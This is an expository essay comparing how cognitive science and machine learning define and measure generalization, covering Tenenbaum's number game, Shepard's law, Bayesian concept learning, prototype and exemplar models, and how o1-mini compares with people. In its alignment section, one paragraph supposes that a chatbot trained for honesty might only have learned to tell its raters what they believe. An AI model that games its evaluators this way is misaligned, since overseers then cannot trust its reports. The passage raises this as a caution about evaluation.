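# What "generalization" means in cognitive science and in machine learning, and how the difference misleads alignment work

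## Three things the word generalization can name

"Generalization" can mean the use of past experience on cases a learner has not met before, the formation of a general idea from particular cases, or the general idea itself. Psychologists study generalization in people and animals. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI that builds systems that learn from data, treat it as the main sign that a system has learned anything useful. The two fields often use the word for different measurements. This difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because much alignment work relies on claims that a system learned something in training, such as honesty or a particular goal, and will carry it into new situations.

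Whether someone has generalized depends on what one wants to know, as a small experiment with numbers shows. In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked eight people to guess which numbers under 100 a computer program accepts. They saw a few accepted numbers, then rated how probable it was that the program would accept each of 30 test numbers. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and the other test numbers near 0.

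A psychologist would probably ask what concept the player formed. Medin and Rips define a concept as a mental representation that picks out a category, and they present this definition as common ground among cognitive scientists. A representation inside a computer can also sort things into those that belong to a category and those that do not. The four numbers do not logically imply "powers of two", though it seems the obvious concept. They also fit "even numbers", "numbers under 80" and "all powers of two except 32".

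Each of these candidates is a hypothesis, a rule that the learner might adopt. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Tenenbaum's players preferred the narrowest rule that was also simple, and Tenenbaum derives this preference from a Bayesian calculation. Other learners have different biases. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) gave 255 sets of examples from the same game to o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model that newer ones have long surpassed. Given a single number, the model mostly accepted only that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and sets such as the multiples of five.

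A machine learning researcher is more likely to ask how often the player is right about further numbers from the same source. The examples a system learns from are its training data, and the fresh examples researchers use to check it are test data. The distribution is the source of the examples, together with how often it produces each one. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) that for decades language researchers usually split one pool of data at random into a training part and a test part, so that both had the same distribution.

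A player can score high on such a test without having learned any interesting concept. Suppose the program accepts the powers of two from 2 to 64, and the tester asks about every number from 1 to 100 that the player has not seen. A player who has memorised the four examples and rejects everything else gets 94 of the 96 answers right, missing only 4 and 32. A player who has settled on "even numbers" gets 52 right. If the tester instead draws only from the numbers the program accepts, as Tenenbaum did when choosing the examples, only 4 and 32 are left to ask about. The player with "even numbers" then gets both right and the memoriser gets both wrong, so which player scores higher depends on how the tester chooses the numbers.

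Out-of-distribution (OOD) cases come from a source that differs from the training distribution. Tenenbaum's game stopped at 100, so any larger number, such as 128, is an OOD case. A player who holds the rule "powers of two" will accept 128, while a player who has only stored the list 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 will reject it. The two players give identical answers up to 100, so the experiment could not distinguish them.

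A logician might ignore the player's score and look only at the rule. In logic, one rule is more general than another if it covers every case the other covers and some more. "Even numbers" is more general than "powers of two from 2 upwards", and both are more general than the list of four examples, whether or not either rule is correct.

### Process, product and application

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) offers a vocabulary for sorting such questions. Its 25 authors work in AI and cognitive science. The project grew out of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in May 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in September 2025. The difficulty they faced, according to co-author Benjamin Paaßen, was that the word "generalization" "means completely different things for AI and humans" (quoted in Nienhaus, *Humans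 and Machines Learn Differently*).

Generalization as a process is the construction of something general from particular cases. In the number game, it is how the player gets from 16, 8, 2 and 64 to "powers of two". Generalization as a product is the result of that process, such as a category, a rule or a trained model. A learner might represent the category "bird" as a definition, a list of attributes with limits on each, one typical bird, a store of remembered birds, or a probability distribution from which to generate new ones. Generalization as application is the use of the product on new cases, such as deciding whether 32 fits the rule. Ilievski and colleagues call this the "operator" sense. When people who work on statistical learning say a model generalizes well, they are nearly always talking about application, meaning that the model predicts new data accurately.

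The paper also distinguishes three kinds of process, a division it takes from French's book on analogy-making, *The subtlety of sameness* (1995). Abstraction turns concrete instances into a schema, a general pattern that keeps only what the instances share. (Psychologists also use "abstract" for ideas with no material referent. *A Taxonomic Analysis of Abstraction* separates this sense from two others.) Extension applies or stretches an existing schema to cover further situations. Analogy adapts a schema to fit a new context. The number player abstracts when they arrive at "powers of two", extends the idea when they decide that one half should count as well, and uses analogy when they see the same pattern in 3, 9 and 27, with tripling in place of doubling.

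Each of the three has a rough counterpart in AI. Learning to classify images from labelled examples is abstraction. Continual learning, in which a trained model keeps learning from new data or tasks, is extension. Transfer learning, which reuses what a model learned on one task for a different one, is closest to analogy.

Extension and application look alike, and the paper does not clearly distinguish them. A workable reading is that extension changes the product, while application leaves it unchanged. For example, someone who accepts 32 has applied the rule, but someone who decides to include one half has changed it.

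Not everyone would accept the process sense. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, lists thirteen operations that minds and machines perform with concepts, and separates generalization from both abstraction and learning. In Shani's notation, abstraction is a function A: Xⁿ → C, which takes n instances and returns a concept. Generalization is G: C × X_new → {0, 1}, which takes a concept and a new instance and returns yes or no. On this usage, a child who picks up the concept zebra from picture books and zoo visits generalizes only when applying it to a subspecies the child has never seen before.

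The choice between process and application does not separate psychologists from AI researchers. In *Unifying Principles of Generalization*, a review of psychological theories, Wu, Meder and Schulz (2025) use the application sense, defining generalization as applying earlier knowledge to unfamiliar situations. AI researchers also disagree among themselves. Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 449 papers on language models and found no real agreement on which kind of generalization matters. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses the word for success in situations that differ qualitatively from a system's earlier experience, which a random split into training and test data does not test.

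Ilievski and colleagues also make the stronger claim that people and machines generalize differently because they use different processes and arrive at different products. Downes, who has often argued that people and artificial neural networks learn in more or less the same way, objects that much of the paper's case rests on traditional machine learning. Thalmann and Schulz (2025) conclude instead that AI systems use the same mechanisms as people, rules and similarity, but abstract and apply patterns differently. The terms process, product and application are useful whoever is right.

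### The same ambiguity among psychologists and neuroscientists

In *How do we generalize?*, Taylor, Cortese and colleagues (2021) set out to decide between two accounts of what the brain does: either it merges several experiences into a general summary, or it stores memories separately and combines them only when a new case requires it. They agreed that both probably happen, and that inconsistent terms were making results hard to compare. They found that "generalization" was being used for at least three kinds of behaviour.

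Similarity-based generalization extends a response to things with similar features. Pavlov's dogs, having learned that a bell meant food, also salivated at similar sounds. Relational generalization does not require similarity. In an experiment by Brogden, dogs repeatedly saw a light and heard a bell together, and then heard the bell together with a shock. Afterwards they also reacted to the light, which had never been paired with a shock.

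Rule-based generalization relies on a rule that a person could put into words. Shanks and Darby asked people to predict which foods would cause an allergic reaction. The foods followed a hidden rule that a pair has the opposite effect to its members on their own. People learned that foods A and B each caused a reaction, then predicted the effect of the pair AB, which they had not seen before. Some generalized from similarity and predicted a reaction, since AB resembles A. Others generalized from the rule and predicted that AB was safe.

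Many researchers, especially in animal learning, reserve "generalization" for the similarity-based kind. They would say Brogden's dogs showed transfer, which means using something learned in one situation in a different one, or more specifically "sensory preconditioning". Taylor and colleagues see an advantage in the narrow usage because it comes with clearer assumptions about the brain. For example, the neural response to a 400 Hz tone is closer to the response to 350 Hz than to 200 Hz, which explains why animals generalize more to 350 Hz. They still keep the broad usage because the different kinds may share mechanisms.

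Taylor and colleagues' more important warning is against equating behaviour with mechanism. A correct response to a new case does not show that the learner built a general representation. The learner may have retrieved a few specific memories and worked out the answer on the spot. The player with a stored list of powers of two is a toy version of this problem. Sleep researchers use the word in almost the opposite way, for an overnight change in memory that no behaviour reveals at the time. Taylor and colleagues decide to use "generalization" only for the observable behaviour and treat the mechanism as a separate question.

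### Four questions to ask of any claim

AI developers train large models in stages, so a case can be new to one stage and familiar from another. The first stage is long and uses general data. The next is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Hupkes and colleagues therefore classify experiments partly by which stages the data change between. Their other criteria are the motive for the study, the type of generalization, the kind of change, and whether the change is natural or artificial.

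A shorter test also works for people and animals. A claim that some learner has generalized is clear once it answers four questions.

1. What did the learner learn from? Tenenbaum's players had four numbers in front of them and years of arithmetic behind them. With large AI systems the training data have grown so much that, as Thalmann and Schulz note, it is hard to separate generalization from experience.
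2. In what respect is the new case new? The number 32 is new only in that the player has not seen it yet, while 128 lies outside the range of the game. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a model that learns from one hospital's medical images and then faces another hospital's. The source has changed but the task has not.
3. Who decides the right answer? In most machine learning tests, the labels on the test data do. In psychology there is often no right answer to be had. Wu and colleagues describe learning "sandwich" from paninis and subs, then accepting a grilled cheese with confidence and perhaps hesitating over a hotdog. The hesitation is the finding, and nobody counts it as an error.
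4. Does the evidence concern behaviour or mechanism? Ratings and test scores are behaviour. A claim about the concept, rule or goal behind them needs, at the least, cases on which the rival hypotheses give different answers, as the rule and the stored list do at 128. Better still is a look inside the learner.

A typical claim in alignment work is that a chatbot's honesty generalized. The developer fine-tuned the chatbot on examples of honest answers, rewarded honesty further with reinforcement learning, and tested the chatbot on new conversations. The chatbot learned from everything in the first stage of training as well as from the examples and the reward. The new conversations might differ from the old ones only in wording, or they might be ones where a lie would earn a better rating. The people who rate the answers decide what counts as honest, and they make mistakes. The resulting score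 measures only behaviour. If the raters were right about every case in the test, the score fits a chatbot that has learned to give whatever answers the raters believe as well as it fits one that has learned to give true answers.

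## Similarity and the range of a concept: how psychologists measure generalization

Psychologists often study generalization by measuring how far a learned response spreads to similar stimuli. After teaching a dog that one tone means food, as Pavlov did with a bell, an experimenter can play other tones and record how much the dog salivates at each. The response is usually strongest at the original tone and weakens as the tones become less like it. Psychologists call this decline a generalization gradient.

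The best width for a bird's generalization gradient depends on how many of the similar-looking things around it are good to eat. If it eats every kind of berry after one good one, it will eventually eat something poisonous, but it will go hungry if it eats only exact copies of the first. Responding to one stimulus and not to another is called discrimination, and it is correct whenever the two have different consequences. A dog that salivates at every sound has not learned to discriminate the sound that signals food from the others.

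### Shepard's law

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed that gradients have the same shape in all species and for all kinds of stimuli. His "universal law of generalization" is

g(d) = exp(−kd)

where g(d) is the probability that a response learned to one stimulus extends to another at distance d, and k sets how fast the curve falls. If k is 0.5, the probability is 0.61 at a distance of 1, 0.37 at 2 and 0.14 at 4. Each further unit of distance removes the same proportion of what is left, here 39%.

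The distance is psychological, not physical. Earlier attempts to find a general rule failed because they relied on physical properties of the stimulus, according to *Object Detection, Recognition, Deep Learning, and the Universal Law of Generalization* (2022). For example, red and violet light lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people find them more alike than red and green.

Shepard inferred the psychological distance between items from how often people or animals confused them. Chater and Vitányi describe the usual experiment in *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*. A person or animal learns a separate response for each of a few items, and the experimenter counts how often the learner gives one item's response to another item. A procedure called multidimensional scaling then places the items as points in a space, with the most often confused pairs closest together.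 If people often confuse A with B and B with C, but seldom A with C, the three points end up roughly in a line with B in the middle.

Shepard's version of the procedure works out the distances from only the rank order of the confusions. It assumes that confusion falls as distance grows, but not whether it falls in a straight line, an exponential curve or some other way. The shape of the curve can therefore still be tested, even though the distances come from the same confusions they are supposed to predict. Shepard found curves close to the exponential for circle sizes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, the last in both people and pigeons.

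### Why the curve should have this shape

Shepard also argued that a sensible learner ought to generalize in this way. In his example, which Shepard and Kannappan restate in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, a bird has eaten one earthworm and meets another that looks slightly different. The first worm belongs to some natural kind whose members are all edible, and these members occupy a region of psychological space, the "consequential region". The bird knows that the region contains the first worm but does not know the region's size or exact position. The probability that the second worm is edible is then the probability that a region containing the first worm also contains the second.

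Suppose the worms differ only in how dark they are, so the region is an interval on a line. If the interval is 4 units long and could lie anywhere that covers the first worm, three quarters of its possible positions also cover a worm 1 unit darker. In general, an interval of length s that covers the first worm also covers a worm d units darker with probability 1 − d/s, which falls to zero when d reaches s and stays there. The bird does not know s, so it must average over the possible lengths. Here is the result if, after eating the first worm, it considers lengths of 2, 4 and 8 equally probable.

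| Distance to second worm | Length 2 | Length 4 | Length 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

For any one length, the probability falls linearly to zero. The average falls steeply at first and then flattens, because the probability for short intervals reaches zero early and only the long ones still contribute.

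With a continuous range of lengths the curve can be exactly exponential. Suppose that before the bird meets any worm, the probability of a length s is proportional to exp(−ks). A long interval is more likely than a short one to cover the first worm, in proportion to its length, so after the meal the probability density becomes k²s·exp(−ks). The average over lengths is then

g(d) = ∫ k²s·exp(−ks)·(1 − d/s) ds = exp(−kd)

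with the integral running from d to infinity. Shepard and Kannappan defend this starting distribution as the one that assumes least about the size of the region (the "maximum entropy" choice). Other reasonable distributions give curves that are approximately exponential.

The gradient changes as the learner finds out more. Shepard and Kannappan simulated this with a small neural network and 20 stimuli ordered along one dimension, like notes on a scale. Training on stimulus 10 produced an exponential curve around it, and training on stimulus 12 added a second peak. When they then presented stimulus 9 without a reward, the response dropped sharply between 10 and 9. In another simulation, the network learned ten responses one after another, all with the same boundary between rewarded and unrewarded stimuli. An eleventh response, trained on a single stimulus, then spread less across that boundary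 than it otherwise would have, because learning to discriminate had moved the two sides further apart in psychological space.

### Tests of the law and objections to it

Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli, because the number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the number of items. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs of 120 animals, 120 fruits and 120 vegetables. They used 214,200 existing ratings of how similar two pictures were. To measure generalization, they also asked 2,406 people in the United States how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in another picture had it. They invented the enzyme so that nobody could answer from knowledge of biology, and they collected 390,819 of these ratings.

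The exponential fitted both kinds of rating better than a straight line, but by very different margins. For the similarity of fruits, it explained 58% of the variation, against 44% for the line. For the enzyme question about fruits, the figures were 32% and 30%. A quadratic curve fitted almost as well as the exponential in every case. The data therefore support a curve that starts steep and flattens out, but they are weaker evidence that the curve is exactly exponential.

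Other tests differ more from Shepard's original experiments. Ken Cheng found exponential gradients in honeybees that had learned where to find sugar water. In *Unsupervised categorization as similarity-based generalization*, Alvarez had people make up names for unfamiliar objects and found that the probability of two objects getting the same name fell exponentially with their dissimilarity.

Chater and Vitányi think Shepard's case is impressive but list several difficulties. In many identification experiments the curve is Gaussian, with exp(−d²) in place of exp(−d), and a popular family of models that classify things by comparing them with remembered examples assumes this shape. One plausible reconciliation is that the curve is Gaussian when people have trouble telling the stimuli apart and exponential when they can do so easily. Another difficulty is that confusion can be asymmetric, whereas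 the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. For example, people misremember an irregular street plan as a neat grid more often than the reverse.

Chater and Vitányi's main worry is that a point in space is too simple a description of many things people think about. To describe a bird, you have to specify how its parts fit together and which part is yellow, and the plot of *Hamlet* is even harder to describe. They propose a different distance, the length of the shortest computer program that turns one description into the other. A photograph and its negative are far apart when compared pixel by pixel, but a very short program converts one into the other. They prove that a version of the law holds for this distance under weak assumptions, though the distance is an ideal that ignores the limits of real minds.

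A good fit also does not show that Shepard's explanation is correct. Frank (2018), in *The Price equation program*, argues that the exponential form follows from one assumption alone, that it should not matter where on the perceptual scale one puts zero. Adding a constant c to every distance multiplies exp(−kd) by exp(−kc), which rescales the curve without changing its shape. If Frank is right, animals could show exponential gradients without estimating consequential regions.

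Chater and Vitányi also point out that most of the evidence for Shepard's law is about confusing one item with another, while his justification for it, the story of the bird, is about inferring something new from past experience. A bird can tell two worms apart and still expect both to be edible. In Marjieh and colleagues' data, similarity ratings and enzyme ratings correlated at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. Noise in the vegetable ratings accounts for some of the gap, but similarity is at best an imperfect guide to how far people will generalize.

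### Several examples at once

Shepard's law covers one known example and one new case. People usually have several examples, and can infer from them a rule that has little to do with distance. Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Casale and others in which people learned to sort simple visual stimuli into two categories, then were tested on stimuli outside the range they had trained on. They sorted the new stimuli successfully only when the categories followed a rule that was easy to put into words.

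Tenenbaum, later joined by Thomas Griffiths, extended Shepard's argument to concepts whose members need not lie close together. In their version, a consequential region can be any set that the learner considers a possible concept. In the number game, these sets include intervals such as "16 to 23" and mathematical sets such as "even numbers".

The prior, P(h), is the probability of each hypothesis h before the learner has seen any examples. Tenenbaum's model had 5,083 hypotheses and gave half of the total probability to mathematical sets and half to intervals.

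The likelihood, P(X | h), is how probable the examples X would be if h were true. Tenenbaum assumed that the program picks its examples at random from the numbers it accepts. If h contains |h| numbers, each has a probability of 1/|h|, so n examples have the likelihood

P(X | h) = 1/|h|ⁿ

if h contains all of them, and zero otherwise. This is the "size principle": smaller hypotheses gain on larger ones, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

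The last part is averaging over the hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood to give the posterior, P(h | X), the probability of each hypothesis given the examples. The probability that the program accepts a new number is the sum of the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses that contain it.

The earlier examples, 16, 8, 2 and 64, fit both "powers of two" and "even numbers". But there are only six powers of two from 2 to 64, and fifty even numbers up to 100, so the examples are (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800, times more likely under "powers of two". If the program accepted all even numbers, it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to pick four powers of two. Even a player who started out thinking "even numbers" a hundred times more plausible should now favour "powers of two" by 48 to 1.

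| Hypothesis | Numbers it contains | Likelihood compared with "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the four examples | 4 | 5 times higher |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 2 times higher |
| Powers of two | 6 | the same |
| Even numbers | 50 | 4,800 times lower |
| Numbers under 80 | 79 | 30,000 times lower |

The top two rows show that the size principle is not enough. The hypothesis with the highest likelihood is always the bare list of examples, which the player who memorises would choose. The prior has to count against such hypotheses, and Tenenbaum's model excludes them as psychologically implausible. Much of the model's success therefore depends on a good choice of hypotheses.

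To see what averaging does, suppose a player considers only the last three hypotheses in the table and thinks them equally probable at the start. After seeing only 16, this player should give the number 10 a probability of 16%, because "even numbers" and "numbers under 80" are both still possible. After all four examples, that probability falls to 0.02%. The full model spreads probability over more hypotheses after a single example, since 16 is also a square number and lies in well over a thousand intervals. Tenenbaum's players were similarly unsure when shown only 16, rating 8 a little above 9, and 17 a little above 87.

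The same calculation produces a gradient when no simple rule fits. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the interval from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the interval from 15 to 24 contains ten, so the examples are only 2.4 times more likely under the narrower interval. Many overlapping intervals remain plausible, and their average falls gradually on both sides. Players' ratings dropped below one half for numbers about 2 or 3 beyond the largest and smallest examples. Tenenbaum concludes that rules and similarity are two ends of one continuum.

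The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in the players' ratings. The figure fell to 74% without the size principle and to 47% without averaging. But the study had only eight players, and later studies with more data have found less support for the size principle.

The principle also depends on how the examples are chosen. If the player chose the numbers and the program only answered yes or no, the player's choices would explain why all four were powers of two, so "powers of two" and "even numbers" would have the same likelihood.

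### People and language models in the number game

Bazigaran and Sohn compared o1-mini's answers with a larger set of human answers from Bigelow and Piantadosi, in which at least nine people judged each number from 1 to 100 for each of the 255 sets of examples. They asked o1-mini every question ten times and averaged its answers. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to measure how far people and o1-mini each departed from several versions of the Bayesian model. The divergence is 0 when two patterns of answers are identical and 1 when they differ as much as possible.

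| Version of the Bayesian model | Divergence from people | Divergence from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, fitted to each | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Most probable hypothesis only, no averaging | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Highest likelihood only, no prior | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The version that described people worst was the best description of o1-mini. After a single example such as 15, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is the set containing only 15, and a learner with no prior against that hypothesis will accept no other number. This would explain why o1-mini seldom went beyond a single number. With more examples, o1-mini became more like people, and with four it was about as close to the standard Bayesian model as they were.

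Bazigaran and Sohn also report that o1-mini relied more on mathematical rules than people did. The best-fitting model put all of the prior probability on rules for o1-mini and 90% for people, so people also had a strong bias toward rules. Some of the remaining difference could come from averaging. If each person in a group applies a different sharp rule, their average responses will form a smooth gradient, and ten runs of one model may vary less than nine people do.

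Other models did worse. DeepSeek-V3 mostly failed to go beyond the examples, and Llama-3-8B sometimes accepted nearly every number and sometimes none. These models are old too, so their results are a poor guide to how current models would do. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tests the inductive reasoning of newer models, including GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, with games where the model must discover a hidden rule. That skill is related to judging how far to generalize from a few given examples, but it is not the same.

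The human answers are also more complicated than Tenenbaum's model allows. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, trained a small neural network to imitate the Bayesian model, then trained it further on human answers to 178 of the 255 sets. On 51 held-out sets, the network's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model.

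The original model made some of its errors because it gave narrow rules too much probability. Given the examples 66 and 78, it assigned "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05, but people mostly answered as if the rule were "even numbers". They may not have noticed the narrower rule, or may not have found two examples convincing. Given 8, 80 and 48, people accepted all the numbers in the 80s, which even the new network did not predict.

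Lake and colleagues tried to improve the Bayesian model by fitting a separate prior for every hypothesis, but this raised the correlation only to 0.67. Fitting the likelihoods as well raised it to 0.78. This suggests that the main problem is the assumption behind the size principle, that every number in a concept is equally likely to be an example. Bazigaran and Sohn's table also suggests this, since the standard model matched people slightly better without the size principle.

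None of these figures is an error rate like those machine learning researchers calculate on held-out data. The enzyme in Marjieh and colleagues' study does not exist, so no participant could be wrong about which fruits contain it. The number sets did come from definite concepts, but Bazigaran and Sohn compared o1-mini with people and the Bayesian model, not with the concept behind each set. They conclude that o1-mini needs more examples than people do, using the human range as the standard. Someone who sees 15 and accepts only 15 is more cautious than most people, but one example is not enough to tell whether that caution is a mistake.

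## Abstraction: categories, rules and analogies

Someone who sorts new cases correctly may have learned a rule, formed an average of the cases they saw, or remembered those cases. Psychologists still disagree about which one people usually do, because all three often lead to the same answers. The most useful experiments use cases where the answers differ.

### Testing hypotheses with cards

In *A Study of Thinking* (1956), Jerome Bruner, Jacqueline Goodnow and George Austin treated concept learning as a search for a rule. Their best-known task used 81 cards, each showing one to three squares, circles or crosses, in red, green or black, inside one to three borders. The experimenter chose a concept, such as "red squares", and pointed to one card that fitted it. The participant then picked other cards, one at a time, and the experimenter said whether each fitted.

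A concept in this task fixes the value of one or more of the four attributes (shape, colour, number of figures and number of borders). Each attribute can have one of three values or be left open, but they can't all be left open, so there are 4⁴ − 1 = 255 possible concepts. The first card reduces these to 15, because the concept must match that card on every attribute it fixes.

Bruner and colleagues described four strategies for finding the right hypothesis. In simultaneous scanning, people keep all the remaining hypotheses in mind and pick cards that eliminate as many as possible. In successive scanning, they test one hypothesis at a time. In conservative focusing, they take the first card as a reference and pick cards that differ from it in one attribute. In focus gambling, they pick cards that differ in several attributes, which saves time if the new card fits but leaves them unsure which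 difference mattered if it doesn't.

Suppose the concept is "red squares" and the first card shows two red squares with one border. Someone using conservative focusing might pick three red squares with one border. That card fits, so the number of figures does not matter. Two green squares do not fit, so colour matters. After two more choices, one for shape and one for borders, only "red squares" is left. This person only has to think about the first card and what each change did, not about 15 hypotheses. Bruner and colleagues also had people work "in their heads", without the cards on view, to see how well each strategy worked when the task was more demanding.

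The strategies suit some concepts better than others. In McGlynn's *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, groups given a version of the task used both focusing and scanning less for "or" concepts, such as "red or square", than for "and" concepts, such as "red and square".

Anyone who solves the card task can state the rule, because the experimenters only used concepts that have one. Many everyday categories do not.

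### Averages and remembered examples

In 1975, Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis asked students to list the attributes of things such as different fruits, and found few attributes that every member of a category had. Instead, the members overlapped, like relatives who share a nose or a walk but have no single trait in common. People judged items that shared more attributes with the rest to be better examples, so an orange is a more typical fruit than an olive. *The Neural Correlates of Similarity- and Rule-based Generalization*, by Milton, Bealing and colleagues, describes artificial categories of this kind, whose members need any three of four typical features.

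According to prototype theory, people learn such a category by forming a summary of it, called the prototype, and judge new items by their similarity to the prototype. Michael Posner and Steven Keele tested this idea in 1968 with patterns of dots. They made distorted copies of a few prototype patterns by moving the dots at random. People learned to sort the copies by the prototype they came from, but did not see the prototypes until the test.

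Adults in such experiments usually classify the prototype as reliably as the copies they trained on, as Diamond (2018) reports in *On the acquisition of pattern encoding skills*. They do less well on new copies, and their accuracy falls as the distortion increases. They also forget the distinctive features of individual copies sooner than what the copies have in common. Many psychologists concluded that people must have stored a summary.

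Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer argued in 1978 that no summary is necessary. According to their exemplar theory, people remember individual examples and put a new item in the category whose examples it most resembles overall. Robert Nosofsky developed this into the generalized context model. With two categories, A and B, the model gives the probability that a person puts item i in A as

P(A | i) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

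where S_A is the total similarity of item i to all the remembered examples of A, and S_B is the same for B. The similarity of two items is exp(−cd), as in Shepard's law, where d is their psychological distance and c is how finely the person distinguishes items. (The full model also raises each total to a power, γ. When γ is above 1, people choose the more similar category more consistently.) For items with clearly separate dimensions, such as size and colour, the distance is usually

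d = w₁|x₁ − y₁| + w₂|x₂ − y₂| + …

where x and y are the two items' values on each dimension, and each weight w is the attention the person gives to that dimension.

A small example shows how this model can produce Posner and Keele's result. Some made-up animals have six features, each with two forms. The prototype of A has the first form of every feature, and the prototype of B has the second. The learner sees four As, which differ from the prototype only in feature 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and four Bs made in the same way. The learner remembers only these eight animals. In this example, each feature on which two animals differ halves their similarity.

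| Test animal | Total similarity to the As | Total similarity to the Bs | Probability of answering "A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype of A, never seen | 4 × 1/2 = 2.00 | 4 × 1/32 = 0.13 | 0.94 |
| One of the four trained As | 1 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.75 | 3 × 1/16 + 1/64 = 0.20 | 0.90 |
| New A that differs in feature 5 | 4 × 1/4 = 1.00 | 4 × 1/16 = 0.25 | 0.80 |

The learner classifies the prototype best, even though the prototype isn't stored in memory. The prototype differs from each of the four stored As in only one feature, while an animal seen in training matches one of them exactly but differs from each of the other three in two features.

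The model also explains the pattern of forgetting. If the learner forgets one of the trained As, the probability of classifying that animal correctly drops from 0.90 to 0.79. For the prototype, it drops only from 0.94 to 0.92, because the other three memories still support it. So the learner behaves as if it had stored an average, although it stored a list of examples and averages them when it classifies an animal.

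Medin and Schaffer designed two categories, A and B, for which prototype theory and exemplar theory make opposite predictions. Items had four features, and the prototype of A was 1111. Two of the As that people learned were 1110 and 1010. Prototype theory predicts that 1110 should be easier, since it has three typical features and 1010 has only two. But 1010 is one feature away from two other As and no Bs, while 1110 is one feature away from one other A and two Bs. Exemplar theory therefore predicts that 1010 should be easier, and people did make fewer errors on it.

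People may still form prototypes despite this result. Taylor and colleagues point out that an average is easier to extract when the members of a category look alike. They cite a brain-imaging study that found signals consistent with a prototype model, and a follow-up in which both kinds of memory developed side by side. People with amnesia can learn to distinguish members of a dot category from random patterns, which suggests they do not need to remember the individual examples. But Taylor and colleagues also ask whether poor memory for examples could simply look like a prototype.

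Outside the laboratory, it is also unclear what counts as one example. Someone who knows the neighbour's dog might store one memory of the dog, or one memory of each meeting with it. A single memory would already be an average over many meetings. Some models avoid the problem by storing clusters of similar experiences, where a cluster can be as small as one example or as large as a whole category.

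A person's success on new cases is therefore weak evidence of abstraction, even when the new cases look quite different from the old ones. In artificial grammar studies, people see strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether strings made from other letters follow the same rules. Redington and Chater argue that, contrary to what many assumed, success with the new letters does not rule out memory for examples, because people could remember parts of the original strings and work out how the new letters correspond to them only when the test begins.

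### Evidence for rules

Better evidence for rules comes from tasks in which people succeed where similarity should fail. *Analogical transfer in perceptual categorization* (Casale, Roeder and Ashby, 2012) reports three experiments of this kind. In tasks like these, people learn to sort striped patches that vary in number of stripes and angle. For some people the categories follow a simple rule, such as "less than 45 degrees is A". For others the correct answer depends on number and angle together, in a way that is hard to put into words. *Absence of cross-modality analogical transfer in perceptual categorization* (Edmunds, Inkster and colleagues, 2020) suggests "more bars than the bars are upright" as a possible description, but acknowledges that nobody is likely to think of it.

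Casale and colleagues then tested people on patches outside the range they had trained on, with the category boundary continuing in the same line. Transfer was almost perfect for the simple rule and absent for the other kind of category. *Categorization*, an article on animal cognition, gives a possible explanation. A person can keep a rule in mind and apply it to anything, whereas learning without a rule ties each response to particular stimuli and spreads only to similar ones.

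Nosofsky's alternative explanation is that applying a simple rule may just mean judging similarity with all of one's attention on one dimension. If the weight for angle is 1 and the weight for number of stripes is 0, the distance between two patches with the same angle is zero, however many stripes they have. A learner who stores only examples will then sort the new patches correctly. Macaques and pigeons have also produced results like Casale's, and pigeons cannot put a rule into words. Maes, De Filippo and colleagues (2015), in *Feature- versus rule-based generalization in rats, pigeons and humans*, add that the two tasks differ in whether they require attention to one dimension or two, as well as in whether a verbal rule exists.

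A similar dispute surrounds a puzzle, adapted from Lance Rips, about whether a round object two inches across is a quarter or a pizza. The object is closer in size to a quarter, but quarters come in only one size and pizzas come in many, so people who answer "pizza" seem to be reasoning from a rule. Milton and colleagues note that Nosofsky and Mark Johansen reproduced the results with a model that stores only examples.

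The "opposites rule" in the food allergy experiment, that a pair of foods has the opposite effect to each food alone, is much harder to explain in this way. The original study was Shanks and Darby's *Feature-Based and Rule-Based Generalization in Human Associative Learning* (1998). During training, people saw some complete patterns, in which foods A and B each caused a reaction alone but not together, while C and D caused one together but not alone. They also saw incomplete patterns. I and J each caused a reaction alone but were never shown together, and K and L caused one together but were never shown alone.

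The test included the missing meals. People who go by similarity should predict a reaction to I and J together and to K alone, while people who have learned the rule should predict neither reaction. Shanks and Darby found that the people who followed the rule were mostly those who had done best in training.

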